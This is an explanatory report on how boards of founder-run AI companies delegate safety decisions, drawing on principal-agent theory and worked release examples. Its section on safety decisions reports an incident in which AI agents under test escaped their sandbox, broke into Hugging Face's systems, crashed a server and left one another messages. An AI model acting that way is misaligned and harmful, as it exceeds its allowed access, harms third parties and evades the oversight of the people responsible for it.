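# How boards delegate safety oversight at AI companies run by their founders

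## Who owns, governs and runs an AI company

A company's board of directors has a legal duty to oversee the business, including the harm its products might do. At the companies that build the most capable AI models, most directors do this part-time. Full-time executives order the safety tests, judge the results and usually decide whether to train a model or put it on sale. Several of these executives founded the company they run, and a few hold enough votes to pick the directors who supervise them. Boards of banks and car makers delegate in much the same way, and economists and lawyers have long studied the arrangement. AI companies also have some untested legal structures and make a product that they themselves describe as potentially catastrophic.

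### Shareholders, directors, executives and founders

Shareholders own the company. They receive shares in return for money or work, and these normally carry a vote and a claim on the profits. Their main legal power is to elect the directors. They also vote on a few major decisions, such as a merger, but they cannot give orders to the staff.

A shareholder can control a company without owning most of it. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the operating company, OpenAI Group, while Microsoft held roughly 27%. But the Foundation alone appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's web page *Our structure*. Founders often get similar control through super-voting shares, which give them far more votes than their economic stake alone would.

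The board sets the company's direction, approves its largest commitments, and appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Directors decide by vote, so a single worried director can ask questions but cannot stop a project alone. They have fiduciary duties to act with care and to put the interests of the company and its shareholders before their own.

Most directors of a large American company are by custom independent, meaning that they are not managers and have no tie to the company that could sway their judgement. Stock exchanges require most listed companies to have an independent majority, but they exempt controlled companies, in which one holder or group can elect most of the directors. SpaceX, Meta and Anthropic are all controlled companies. Dastin, Kerber and Wang (2026) reported in *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain Board Control* that SpaceX had told prospective investors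 its board would not need an independent majority. They noted that Meta has kept one anyway. They also cited a 2024 study by the National Association of Corporate Directors, which found that insiders made up a board majority at only 3% to 4% of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares.

A board committee is a small group of directors who do part of the board's work, such as checking the accounts or setting executives' pay. The board or the company's governing documents set its powers, and may let it make decisions or only recommend them. Companies also set up councils of employees, often with similar names, but these are part of management, which the board supervises.

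The chief executive runs the company with authority that legally comes from the board, which can limit or revoke it. In practice, boards leave nearly all operating decisions to the chief executive, who hires the other senior managers, allocates the budget and largely decides what the directors discuss. The chief executive usually also sits on the board.

Starting a company does not in itself give a person any special legal standing, vote or office. A founder's power comes from shares, a management post, a board seat or the loyalty of employees. A founder-executive (a founder who also holds a senior management post) may have all of these. Titles do not always show who does the work. *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026) relayed a report in The Verge that Sam Altman remained OpenAI's chief executive while another co-founder, Greg Brockman, had taken charge of daily operations.

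### Principals and agents

To delegate is to hand someone else a decision that is yours to make. Economists call the one who hands it over the principal and the one who takes it on the agent. A car owner who lets a mechanic decide what needs fixing is a principal, and the mechanic is the agent. (Software that carries out tasks on its own is an "AI agent", which is a separate use of the word.)

The principal-agent problem is the loss that arises when an agent has different aims from the principal and also knows or does things that the principal cannot see. Both conditions are necessary. A car owner would not need to watch a mechanic who cared only about the owner's interests, and an owner who could see and understand every repair could object in time. The problem can arise even when the agent is honest, because the mechanic may sincerely believe in replacing parts early while the owner might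 have preferred to wait if they had known.

The board is the principal of the chief executive, who is in turn the principal of the safety staff. Each principal delegates decisions but keeps the right to overrule them, though that right can give it little control in practice. Formal authority is the legal right to make or reverse a decision, while real authority is effective control over it and usually lies with whoever has the information. If a board approves every new model based on a short summary from the chief executive, the board has formal authority over releases, but the chief executive has most of the real authority.

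### The safety decisions at stake

An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows what kinds of decision are involved. AI agents that the company was testing escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, has pieced together the sequence from public statements. Boards and executives of AI companies have to settle, or leave someone else to settle, at least these matters:

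1. Starting a training run, the long computation that produces a model. The choice fixes much of what the model will be able to do, and the company makes it before anyone can test the result. OpenAI took steps to slow its training after the break-in, and restarted its largest run on August 28.
2. Using a model inside the company. Staff test new models, and may put them to work on code and research, before any customer sees them. The attack on Hugging Face began at this stage, during tests on which OpenAI had not run the software that monitors its models' written reasoning.
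3. Releasing a model, which means making it available outside the company. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, described the trade-off to TIME in 2024: the company gains commercially from more time in the market with the best model, while its researchers gain confidence from more time spent testing.
4. Pausing a training run, a test or a product already in use. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the tests and advised that there was no need to stop it. AI agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed its cyber tests on July 7.
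5. Reporting an incident to the board, the authorities, the people affected or the public. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made it public.

According to Not For Private Gain, employees made many of these decisions. The group could not tell from the public record whether the directors on OpenAI's safety committee had heard about the earlier escapes. Its reading is adversarial, and hindsight makes the June advice look worse than it may have looked at the time. But letting a test continue was plainly a safety decision, and it is hard to see how a part-time board could make many such decisions itself. Some delegation is unavoidable, but a board can choose which decisions to keep and what it must be told about the rest.

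### Public benefit corporations and safety frameworks

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The PBC form legally allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but leaves them to decide how much weight to give each.

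A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what safeguards those capabilities require and who decides. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI is to stop developing a model if it judges that the model has reached a "critical" level of capability in areas such as cyber attack. OpenAI writes the framework itself and can revise it.

### Five companies compared

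The table describes the companies as of late 2026. SpaceX has owned xAI, which makes the Grok models, since February 2026. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the relevant board is Alphabet's.

| Company | Founders who still run it | Who elects the board | Who handles safety at board level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman (chief executive), Greg Brockman (president) | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors of OpenAI Group | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board |
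| Anthropic | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president and board chair) | An independent trust elects a majority; shareholders elect the rest, with 50.1% of the vote in the founders' hands | Safety and risk committee |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk (chief executive and chairman) | Holders of super-voting shares, chiefly Musk, elect 51%; all voting shareholders elect the rest | The whole board; no safety committee named in the June 2026 prospectus |
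| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg (chief executive and chairman) | Shareholders, with a majority of votes in Zuckerberg's hands | Audit and risk oversight committee, for risk in general |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis (chief executive) | Alphabet's shareholders; Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold roughly half the votes | Alphabet's board, for risk in general; DeepMind's own safety councils are internal |

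Founders run every company in the table, but their power over the board varies. At OpenAI, Altman and Brockman have no special votes that would let them choose directors. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and runs it for a parent company that two other founders dominate. At Anthropic, the founders' votes matter for only a minority of board seats, according to Financial Express's account of the company's prospectus. Only Musk and Zuckerberg can clearly choose most of the directors who supervise them.

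The last column lists different kinds of bodies. OpenAI's committee belongs to the nonprofit, one level above the company whose models it reviews, and can halt a release. Zico Kolter chairs it, and the OpenAI Foundation has added Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Anthropic's committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. When SpaceX prepared to go public, it planned only an audit committee and a combined compensation and nominating committee. At Google DeepMind, bodies such as the Responsibility and Safety Council advise on whether a project should go ahead, but their members work for the executives whose projects they review. A committee of outside directors avoids that problem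 but knows less about the work.

### The public, and the chain of delegation

Much of the risk falls on people who are not in the table. The Standard noted that Anthropic itself has warned that AI could kill up to 8 billion people. Yet members of the public do not elect directors, cannot dismiss a chief executive and have no right to see safety test results. They are not principals, even where a company's charter names humanity as the beneficiary. Israel told TIME that he knew of no way for the public to sue Anthropic's board for neglecting its mission, and called the PBC form "a flexibility, not a mandate". In Delaware, only shareholders with a sizeable stake can bring such a suit, and they are seldom the people who would gain most from a costly delay.

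OpenAI is a partial exception because a charity controls it, and state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used this authority to obtain a promise that OpenAI's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, in safety and security decisions. The attorneys general therefore represent the public, but the public cannot direct them on a particular model.

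The owners, or whoever holds the votes, choose the directors. The directors appoint the chief executive, who hires the safety staff to run the tests and decides how many people, how much computing power and how much time they get. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its June listing, describes a conventional division of responsibility in which the board oversees the most significant risks, while management is directly responsible for assessing them and putting controls in place.

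No one in the chain of control can easily bypass the next level down. Anthropic's trust can elect and remove most of the directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out that the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule Amodei or replace him, by which time customers might well be using the model.

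Information also has to travel up from the staff to the board. As early as May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were leaving one another messages. The team did not understand what this meant, and a board can hardly act on a warning that nobody below it has recognised.

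## Why an executive may decide differently from the board

A chief executive can be honest, capable and well informed and still release a model that the board would have held back. Economists explained why in a series of papers on contracts and organisations that began in 1976. Much of their reasoning applies to AI companies, and a hypothetical release decision helps show which parts do.

### One release, two thresholds

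Suppose a company has finished training a model. Releasing it would bring a gain of V = 1, and a serious failure would cause a loss of L = 20, counting harm to outsiders as well as to the company. If the probability of failure is p, release is worth V − pL on average. A board that counts the whole loss wants to release only if p is below V/L, which is 5%.

The executive faces different consequences. Release brings a private benefit b, which might be prestige, the pleasure of beating a rival or the satisfaction of seeing years of work in use. Failure costs the executive only a share s of the loss, since most of the harm falls on other people. The executive therefore releases whenever V + b is greater than spL, or in other words whenever p is below

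t = (V + b) / (sL).

If b is 0.2 and s is 0.4, t is 1.2/8, or 15%. If the executive bears more of the loss, with s at 0.75, t falls to 8%. The board and the executive agree about any model with a risk below 5% or above t, and disagree about models in between.

In this example, vanity and ambition, represented by the private benefit b, matter less than the share of the loss the executive bears. An executive with the same b who bore the whole loss would stop at 6%, while one with no private benefit who bore 40% of the loss would stop at 12.5%. The gap between the executive's threshold and the board's also widens as the possible harm grows, because there is a limit to what one person can lose. Suppose the executive's job, fortune and reputation are together worth 8, as s = 0.4 implies when L is 20. If L rises to 200, the board's threshold drops from 5% to 0.5%, but the executive's stays at 15%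 because the executive still has only 8 to lose.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, traced this kind of disagreement to part-ownership. A sole owner who spends a dollar of the company's money on a grander office loses a dollar. An owner-manager who has sold 5% of the shares loses only 95 cents and so spends a little more. The temptation to overspend grows as the manager's stake shrinks. Their examples of such spending included thick carpets and "a larger than optimal computer to play with".

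"Theory of the Firm" (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) divides agency costs, the costs that arise when a principal such as a board delegates decisions to an agent such as a chief executive, into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent, through inspections, budget limits and operating rules. Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guarantees, such as paying for outside tests and promising to publish the results. The residual loss is the harm from decisions that still go wrong. A sensible principal does not try to eliminate this loss, because beyond some point more checks cost more than the mistakes they would prevent.

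Jensen and Meckling also showed that investors offer less for shares when they foresee that a founder will indulge in private benefits. The founder therefore bears the whole expected cost at the time of sale and has a reason to accept some monitoring. Their result holds even for outside shares that carry no votes. But this protection works through the share price, so it doesn't extend to the people an AI model might harm, who aren't buying anything and get no discount in advance for the risk.

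### Paying for results

A board can reward the executive for good outcomes and punish bad ones, but it often sees the results without seeing what the executive did. Economists call this problem hidden action or moral hazard, and Holmstrom (1979) analyzed it in *Moral hazard and observability*. Results depend on luck as well as effort, so an agent who dislikes risk wants extra pay for bearing that risk. The best contract therefore ties pay to results only in part, and the agent puts in less than full effort. In Holmstrom's numerical example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. Under the best possible contract when the owner sees only when the machine breaks down, the repairman works half as hard as he would if the owner could watch.

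Results are an even poorer guide when disasters are rare. Suppose that p varies from model to model and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20%. The models released by the executive with the 15% threshold then have an average risk of 7.5%, and those released by the executive with the 8% threshold average 4%. After ten releases, the bolder executive has a 46% chance of having had no disasters, and the more careful one has a 66% chance. A board that judged them by their records would often approve of both.

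Holmstrom's main result is that any free information about what the agent did, however noisy, allows a better contract if it adds something to what the outcome already reveals. If the owner can find out which part of the machine failed, he need not penalize the repairman for a part outside the repairman's control. Information usually costs money, but Holmstrom pointed out that a principal can save some by investigating only after a bad result or by checking at random. A board worried about catastrophe can't reasonably wait for one before investigating, so random checks suit it better.

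Measuring one part of a job more closely can also backfire. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered agents with several duties, only some of which the principal can measure. Paying for the measurable duties draws attention away from the rest. For example, a factory worker paid by the piece makes more goods but neglects the machine. Critics of performance pay for teachers feared that teachers would drill pupils for the test at the expense of curiosity and good writing. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the answers to improve her own rating. The harder it is to measure one duty, the weaker the rewards should be for others that compete with it for the agent's time. In some cases a flat salary works best, even when the agent would respond strongly to a bonus.

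An AI executive's results on revenue, users, benchmark scores and launch dates are easy to count, but careful safety work mostly prevents accidents, and prevented accidents are hard to count. A large bonus for growth would therefore lead the executive to neglect safety work, even if the board never intended that. A bonus for good safety test results might do little better, since staff could train models to pass the tests, much as teachers drill pupils for exams.

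Holmstrom and Milgrom identified two ways around the problem that do not require measuring the neglected duty. One is to restrict the activity that competes with it, for example by forbidding any release before testing is complete. The other is to split the work, giving one person the easily measured duties and strong incentives, and another person the remaining duties and a steadier salary. This is a reason for AI companies not to pay safety staff bonuses tied to growth. Splitting the work helps less with the chief executive, whose job is largely to weigh growth against safety.

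### Proposing and approving

A board can, however, divide up a single decision. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, broke the process into four steps:

1. Initiation: someone proposes a course of action.
2. Ratification: someone chooses which proposals go ahead.
3. Implementation: someone carries them out.
4. Monitoring: someone measures how well it went and sets the rewards.

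"Separation of Ownership and Control" (Fama and Jensen, 1983) calls the initiation and implementation of decisions "decision management", and their ratification and monitoring "decision control". Fama and Jensen argued that where the managers of a decision do not bear most of its financial consequences, an organisation tends to survive only if other people control the decision. They found this separation in large companies, professional partnerships, mutual funds and charities, almost always with a board at the top that could hire and fire the senior managers. The only exception they knew of among organisations funded by donations was the Roman Catholic Church.

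At an AI company, a product team might propose a launch and engineers carry it out, while other people approve it and monitor the results. If the chief executive sets the launch date, approves the launch and later judges whether it went well, nobody else is exercising decision control.

Fama and Jensen expected a large company's board to include several senior managers, because they know things about one another's work that no outsider would learn. They thought these managers needed protection from reprisals by colleagues. No one can buy a badly run charity and replace its managers, so a charity's board has to check managers more strictly and usually includes few or no employees. By the same reasoning, a company whose founder holds enough votes to block any takeover should have a board more like a charity's.

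Fama and Jensen used the survival of organisations as evidence, which limits what their argument can show about safety. Organisations survive by satisfying customers and investors, so an AI company could outlast its rivals by releasing models quickly even if most of the risk fell on other people. Fama and Jensen also believed that a chief executive who escaped control would make the company less able to survive competition. That may be true in the long run, but competition could act too late to prevent a catastrophe.

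Separate approval is also worth little if the people who approve do not understand the proposal. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a model of this, and gave a board and its management as one example of where it applies. Let E be the probability that the directors learn enough to judge for themselves, and e the probability that the executive does. Informed directors choose what suits them best, which is worth B. If only the executive is informed, the directors accept the executive's proposal, which is worth αB to them, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well their aims match. The board can then expect

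EB + (1 − E)eαB,

less the cost of informing itself. If the directors master one proposal in ten and the executive nine in ten, the board's own choice prevails 10% of the time and the executive's 81%. In the remaining 9% of cases nobody knows enough to act. The board keeps its full legal power throughout.

Directors fully understand fewer proposals when they have many to consider or little time. Aghion and Tirole remarked that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it. A short product life has a similar effect, because every week of checking shortens the time in which the product sells. AI models go out of date within months, so the pressure to approve them after a cursory look must be strong. An executive may also have a reason to bring a proposal late if the board would dislike it, and Aghion and Tirole suggested that a principal, such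 as a board, might treat lateness as a warning sign.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an executive who expects closer oversight and interference from the directors puts less work into finding out which option is best. If the two sides' aims differ widely, the executive may also withhold information that would help the board overrule the proposal. Aghion and Tirole confined these effects to decisions in which nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Where both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, as with embezzlement, more checking improves behaviour. Directors can therefore check as often as they like whether staff ran the required tests, but if they interfere in the judgement of whether the results justify a release, the executive may study the question less carefully or tell them less.

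The argument that an uninformed board should rubber-stamp the executive's proposal rests on an assumption that fits AI badly. Aghion and Tirole assumed that the executive's favourite project is no worse for the board than doing nothing. In the worked example, releasing a model with a 15% risk is worth 1 − 3 = −2, which is much worse than doing nothing. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole considered a project that would do the board real damage. If the executive can supply evidence that the board can verify, even an uninformed board should then withhold approval until the evidence rules that project out.

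### When to trust a biased expert

The board may still have reason to delegate some decisions. Aghion and Tirole advise a principal, here the board, to keep decisions that matter greatly to it and to delegate those too novel for it to have built up expertise. A model release matters greatly to the board and is often novel in this way, so their advice can support either choice.

Suppose again that the risk p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20%, and that only the executive knows its value. A board deciding alone must go by the average risk of 10%. At that risk a release is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the board never releases anything and gets 0.

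If it hands over the decision, the executive releases a fraction t/0.2 of the models, at an average risk of t/2. The result is worth (t/0.2) × (1 − 10t), which rearranges to

0.125 − 50(t − 0.05)².

The board would gain 0.125 by delegating to a perfectly aligned executive, whose t is 5%. Bias reduces that gain by a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between t and 5%. The board therefore gains 0.08 by delegating to the executive with the 8% threshold, but loses 0.375 with the one whose threshold is 15%. Delegation beats a complete refusal to release as long as t is below 10%, because the value of the executive's knowledge then exceeds the penalty for bias. A board can therefore rationally give the decision to someone it knows to be biased.

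The board needs some idea of what t is. If it could not tell which of these two executives it had hired and thought each equally likely, it would lose about 0.15 on average by delegating.

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compared delegating a decision to an expert with asking for the expert's advice and then deciding. He found that the principal does better to delegate, provided that the conflict between their aims is small relative to the principal's own uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than full delegation does, unless the conflict is extreme.

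A board can do worse by hearing the executive's advice and then deciding than by letting the executive decide, because an executive who expects the board to correct for bias will shade the advice. Suppose the right testing period for a model is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months, only the executive knows it, and the executive always wants one month less than the board. If the executive decides, the model gets one month too little testing. If the board decides, it will add a month to whatever the executive proposes, the executive will propose less to compensate, and the board will soon learn nothing from exact figures. The most the executive can credibly convey is whether the right period is under or over eight months. The board then chooses four months or ten, and is wrong by an average of 1.7 months.

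The result changes when a decision has only two possible answers, as a release decision does. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, studied choices of this kind, such as whether a bank should grant a loan that its own loan officer recommends. They found that hearing advice and keeping the decision is as good as delegating when the bias is small, and better when it is large. The worked example shows the same pattern. When the executive with the 8% threshold recommends release, the average risk is 4%, so the board follows the recommendation and gets 0.08, the same as if it had delegated. When the executive with the 15% threshold recommends release, the average risk is 7.5%, so the board ignores the recommendation and gets 0 instead of losing 0.375.

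*Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) also disputes Dessein's conclusion about vetoes. In Marino's model, a veto can be better than delegation even when the bias is small, because it deters the agent from proposing some of the worst projects. The case for full delegation is therefore strongest for matters of degree, such as how long to test or how much computing power safety research should get. For a yes-or-no release, a board loses little except time by deciding for itself after hearing from the executive.

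Aghion and Tirole described a compromise in which the agent (here, the executive) acts without permission and the principal (the board) can step in afterwards, though doing so has drawbacks. A company can do this with a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that the public has downloaded. Stepping in late also does not undo harm that has happened.

### What an independent estimate is worth

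The board could instead learn the true value of p, free of charge, from someone other than the executive, such as an outside laboratory or a risk officer who answers to the directors. It would then release every model below 5% and get 0.125, whichever executive it has. For a board with the 8% executive, this information is worth 0.045, the difference between 0.125 and 0.08. For a board with the 15% executive, it is worth 0.125 if the board would otherwise have released nothing, and 0.5 if the board had already delegated the decision.

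Real evaluators make mistakes. Suppose this one reports only whether p is above or below 5%, and is right nine times in ten at every level of risk. A board that relied on the evaluator alone would get 0, because most models in the example are above 5% and the few it wrongly reports as below are bad enough to cancel the gains. The 15% executive's advice is also worth 0 by itself. But if the board releases only when both are in favour, it gets 0.0625, because the executive, though biased, refuses to release anything above 15%, and those are the models on which the evaluator's mistakes would do the most harm.

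| What the board does | With the 8% executive | With the 15% executive |
|---|---|---|
| Decides with no information | 0 | 0 |
| Delegates the decision | 0.08 | −0.375 |
| Hears the executive, then decides | 0.08 | 0 |
| Also hears an evaluator who is right nine times in ten | 0.108 | 0.0625 |
| Knows p exactly | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The evaluator has to be fairly accurate to be useful. With the 15% executive, an evaluator who was right less than 80% of the time would add nothing, because the board would still refuse every release. Holmstrom's rule that any informative signal has value applies to pay, which a principal can adjust by a few dollars. The board can only approve or refuse a release, so information helps only if it is strong enough to change that decision.

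Garfagnini and colleagues similarly found that a principal with some information of its own should never delegate unconditionally. They also found that requiring both sides to vote in favour works less well than advice, because an agent whose vote counts only if the principal also votes yes can be less careful.

### Where the example breaks down

The board in the example wants what is best for everyone, but real boards may not. Directors may own shares, admire the founder, or owe their seats to the chief executive. Fama and Jensen thought it natural for managers to nominate the outside directors. Suppose the directors and the executive both have a threshold of 12%. They agree about every release and have no principal-agent problem between them, yet each model the company considers brings an average loss of 0.12 once everyone's losses are counted. An independent estimate would not help, because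 the directors would use it to apply the same 12% threshold.

No one knows p, either. Holmstrom's basic model assumes that principal and agent agree on the probabilities, which is reasonable for machine breakdowns, but there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and well-informed people's estimates differ by large factors. Such disagreement can matter as much as bias. Suppose an executive has no private benefit, bears the whole loss and sincerely wants to stop at 5%, but estimates every risk at a third of its true size. That executive will release models with true risks of up to 15%, and the board's loss will be the same 0.375. Changing the executive's pay would make no difference. The board would also have trouble telling this executive from a reckless one, or knowing whether its own estimate was the mistaken one.

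The executive may also be more cautious than the board. Fama and Jensen argued that owner-managers with most of their wealth in one company tend to avoid risky investments, and Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that an agent who owns a valuable asset may take too much care of it. Some founders of AI companies also say they entered the field because they feared the technology. In the example, an executive who refuses to release anything above 2% earns the board 0.08, the same as one who stops at 8%. A commercially minded board might well press such an executive to release more.

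Too much caution harms the board less than too little. An executive who never releases anything deprives the board of the 0.125 it could have gained, while one who releases everything leaves it with −1, which is 1.125 worse than the ideal. This difference follows from the assumption that the loss from failure is twenty times the gain from success, so anyone who thinks that ratio is too high has less reason to prefer a cautious executive.

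## When the founder is both owner and executive

A board that distrusts its chief executive can block a release, ask an outsider for a second opinion or replace the executive. These remedies are less reliable when the founder runs the company, chairs the board and holds most of the shareholder votes, because the directors then owe their seats to the person they oversee.

### One person in three roles

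At a company with a hired chief executive, the shareholders elect the directors, the directors supervise the chief executive, and the chief executive manages the staff. When the founder is chief executive and also holds a majority of the votes, the founder elects the directors, sits on the board that supervises the chief executive, and supplies most of the information the board uses. Fama and Jensen argued that different people should propose and approve a decision. A founder in this position can do both, and can also judge the results.

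The other directors still owe their legal duties to the company, not the founder, and can vote against a proposal. But the founder can leave a troublesome director off the next list of candidates, and at many companies can remove the director before the next election.

A board can normally dismiss a chief executive by majority vote, whoever owns the shares. But a founder with voting control can then replace the directors, and the new directors can reappoint the founder. A board that foresees this is unlikely to dismiss the founder.

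Founders can also have power over a board without any votes, if staff trust their judgement more than the directors'. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, though he had no voting control. A safety researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous can usually appeal to their manager's superior, but a manager who is also the chair and controlling shareholder has none.

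| | Hired chief executive | Founder without voting control | Founder with most of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | Shareholders, usually from the board's own list | Shareholders or a parent company | The founder |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The board | The board or parent company, at the risk of losing staff | The board on paper, until the founder replaces it |
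| Whose judgement the staff follow | The chief executive's, while the board supports it | Often the founder's, even against the board | The founder's |

### How success buys a gentler board

Even an executive with no shares gains influence over the board by doing well. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how a board could supervise a chief executive who helps choose its members. In their model, nobody initially knows how able the chief executive is. The directors revise their opinion after seeing early results, then bargain with the executive over pay and who will fill vacant seats. Independent directors investigate harder and are more willing to dismiss an executive who turns out to be weak, so the executive would like fewer of them. The better the executive looks compared with any likely successor, the more the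 board concedes.

Suppose a good chief executive is worth 10 to the company, a bad one 0, and a successor 5 on average. If the directors think the current executive has a 50% chance of being good, a thorough investigation is worth 2.5 to them, because half the time it would lead them to replace a bad executive with a successor worth 5. After several good years, they raise that chance to 90%. An investigation is now worth only 0.5, while they would lose 4 on average if the executive left. If the executive threatens to leave unless some friendlier directors join, it makes sense for the board to agree.

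One model of board composition predicts that boards become less independent the longer a successful chief executive stays, and that they add independent directors after bad results. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003), a survey of the evidence, found that boards do seem to change with the chief executive's bargaining power. It also found that a board's composition was related to its decisions on executive pay and on replacing the chief executive, but not to the company's overall performance.

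Founders bargain from a strong position because few companies have a convincing substitute for the person who built them, and a founder with a majority of the votes does not have to bargain. SpaceX warned investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), a draft of the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that it might not find a suitable replacement for Elon Musk in time, or at all.

The successes that lead a board to supervise a chief executive less closely are mostly commercial, which is a problem for safety. Directors who have stopped scrutinising the executive's judgement about revenue have probably also stopped scrutinising it about risk. A clean safety record would strengthen the executive's position with the board too, though a reckless executive can have one by luck.

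### Why a stricter board may hear less

Replacing friendly directors with strict ones also has a drawback, because the chief executive may tell strict directors less. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) note that directors both advise the chief executive and monitor him. They give better advice if he tells them what he knows, but they can also use that information to decide when to overrule him. An executive who dislikes losing control will weigh the better advice against the interference when deciding how much to tell them.

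In Adams and Ferreira's model, an executive who already knows about a problem decides whether to tell the board. If good advice gains him 1 and being overruled loses him 4, he will tell the directors as long as he expects them to overrule him less than a quarter of the time. He would therefore tell a board that would overrule him in 20% of cases, but not one that would do so in 50%. Aghion and Tirole had earlier argued that interference discourages an executive from finding things out in the first place.

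Adams and Ferreira concluded that shareholders can be better off with a fairly friendly board, at least where a single board both advises and monitors the executive. Separating the two roles eases the conflict between them, because the executive can then confide in advisers who can't overrule him.

In *Strong Managers, Weak Boards?*, Adams and Ferreira (2009) added the executive's own shareholding to the analysis. A larger shareholding makes executives more willing to share information with the board because they gain more from good advice, but the private benefits of being in charge make them less willing because they lose those benefits when the board intervenes. Founders tend to have large shareholdings and to enjoy being in charge, so it is hard to predict whether they will be franker than hired managers. A founder who holds most of the votes has little to fear from candour, so the board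 may be well informed and still unable to do much.

*Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) presents a model in which boards should be friendlier when the chief executive knows much more than the directors, and less friendly when information is easy to get. By that reasoning, an AI company needs a friendly board less if it gives its directors independent test results. The case for friendliness is also weak for information that staff must report even if the executive objects.

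### The dispute over super-voting shares

Some legal scholars think founders should keep control because nobody else can judge what they are trying to do. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, Goshen and Hamdani (2016) argued that an entrepreneur may see value in a plan but be unable to prove it to investors, because the evidence is hard to convey or the two sides disagree. Investors with the power to intervene might stop the plan too soon. The paper's example was Henry Ford, whose early backers wanted cars to sell while he wanted to keep improving the design.

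Goshen and Hamdani distinguished a founder's pursuit of a vision for the company from the private benefits that worried Jensen and Meckling. If the vision succeeds, every shareholder profits in proportion to their holding, so a founder can want control without wanting to take anything from the others. Goshen and Hamdani argued that courts should leave a controlling founder's business decisions alone but intervene when the founder deals with the company for personal gain.

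Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, objected to dual-class arrangements that last forever, even if a founder might be the best leader when a company first sells shares to the public. Markets change, founders age, and the person with the best idea in one decade may not have it in the next. One of their examples was Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media company Viacom into his nineties, amid litigation over his mental capacity.

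Founders also tend to sell shares over time while keeping control. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder can keep a majority of the votes with about 9.1% of the shares. If giving up control would raise the company's value by $10 billion, a founder with 10% of the shares would gain $1 billion, and would refuse if being in charge was worth more to them than that. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore proposed that super-voting rights should expire after a fixed period, such as 10 or 20 years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

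The two positions are compatible for a young company. They conflict when the founder has been in control for many years and outsiders still cannot tell whether the founder's vision is sound. Goshen and Hamdani would then hold investors to the terms they accepted when they bought the shares, while Bebchuk and Kastiel would require the founder to ask investors to renew that control.

### What happens to founder-run companies

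The evidence on founder chief executives is fairly favourable. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, found that founders ran 11% of the largest listed American companies. Equal investments in these founder-run companies from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten a comparable benchmark by 8.3% a year, or by 4.4% after adjusting for industry and other differences between the companies and their executives. Founder-run companies also spent more on research and development.

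Boards and investors have usually replaced weaker founders by the time a company is large and listed, so the founders still running such companies tend to be the stronger ones. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2009), in *Understanding the Relationship between Founder-CEOs and Firm Performance*, tried to correct for such effects by using facts that recent results could hardly have influenced, such as the number of founders and the proportion who had died. They still found that having a founder in charge improved performance.

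Founder control looks more costly at young private companies. Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, studied 6,130 American start-ups and found that a founder's keeping the chief executive's post and keeping control of the board were each associated with a valuation 17% to 22% lower. Wasserman's explanation was that founders who insist on control have more trouble attracting money and skilled people.

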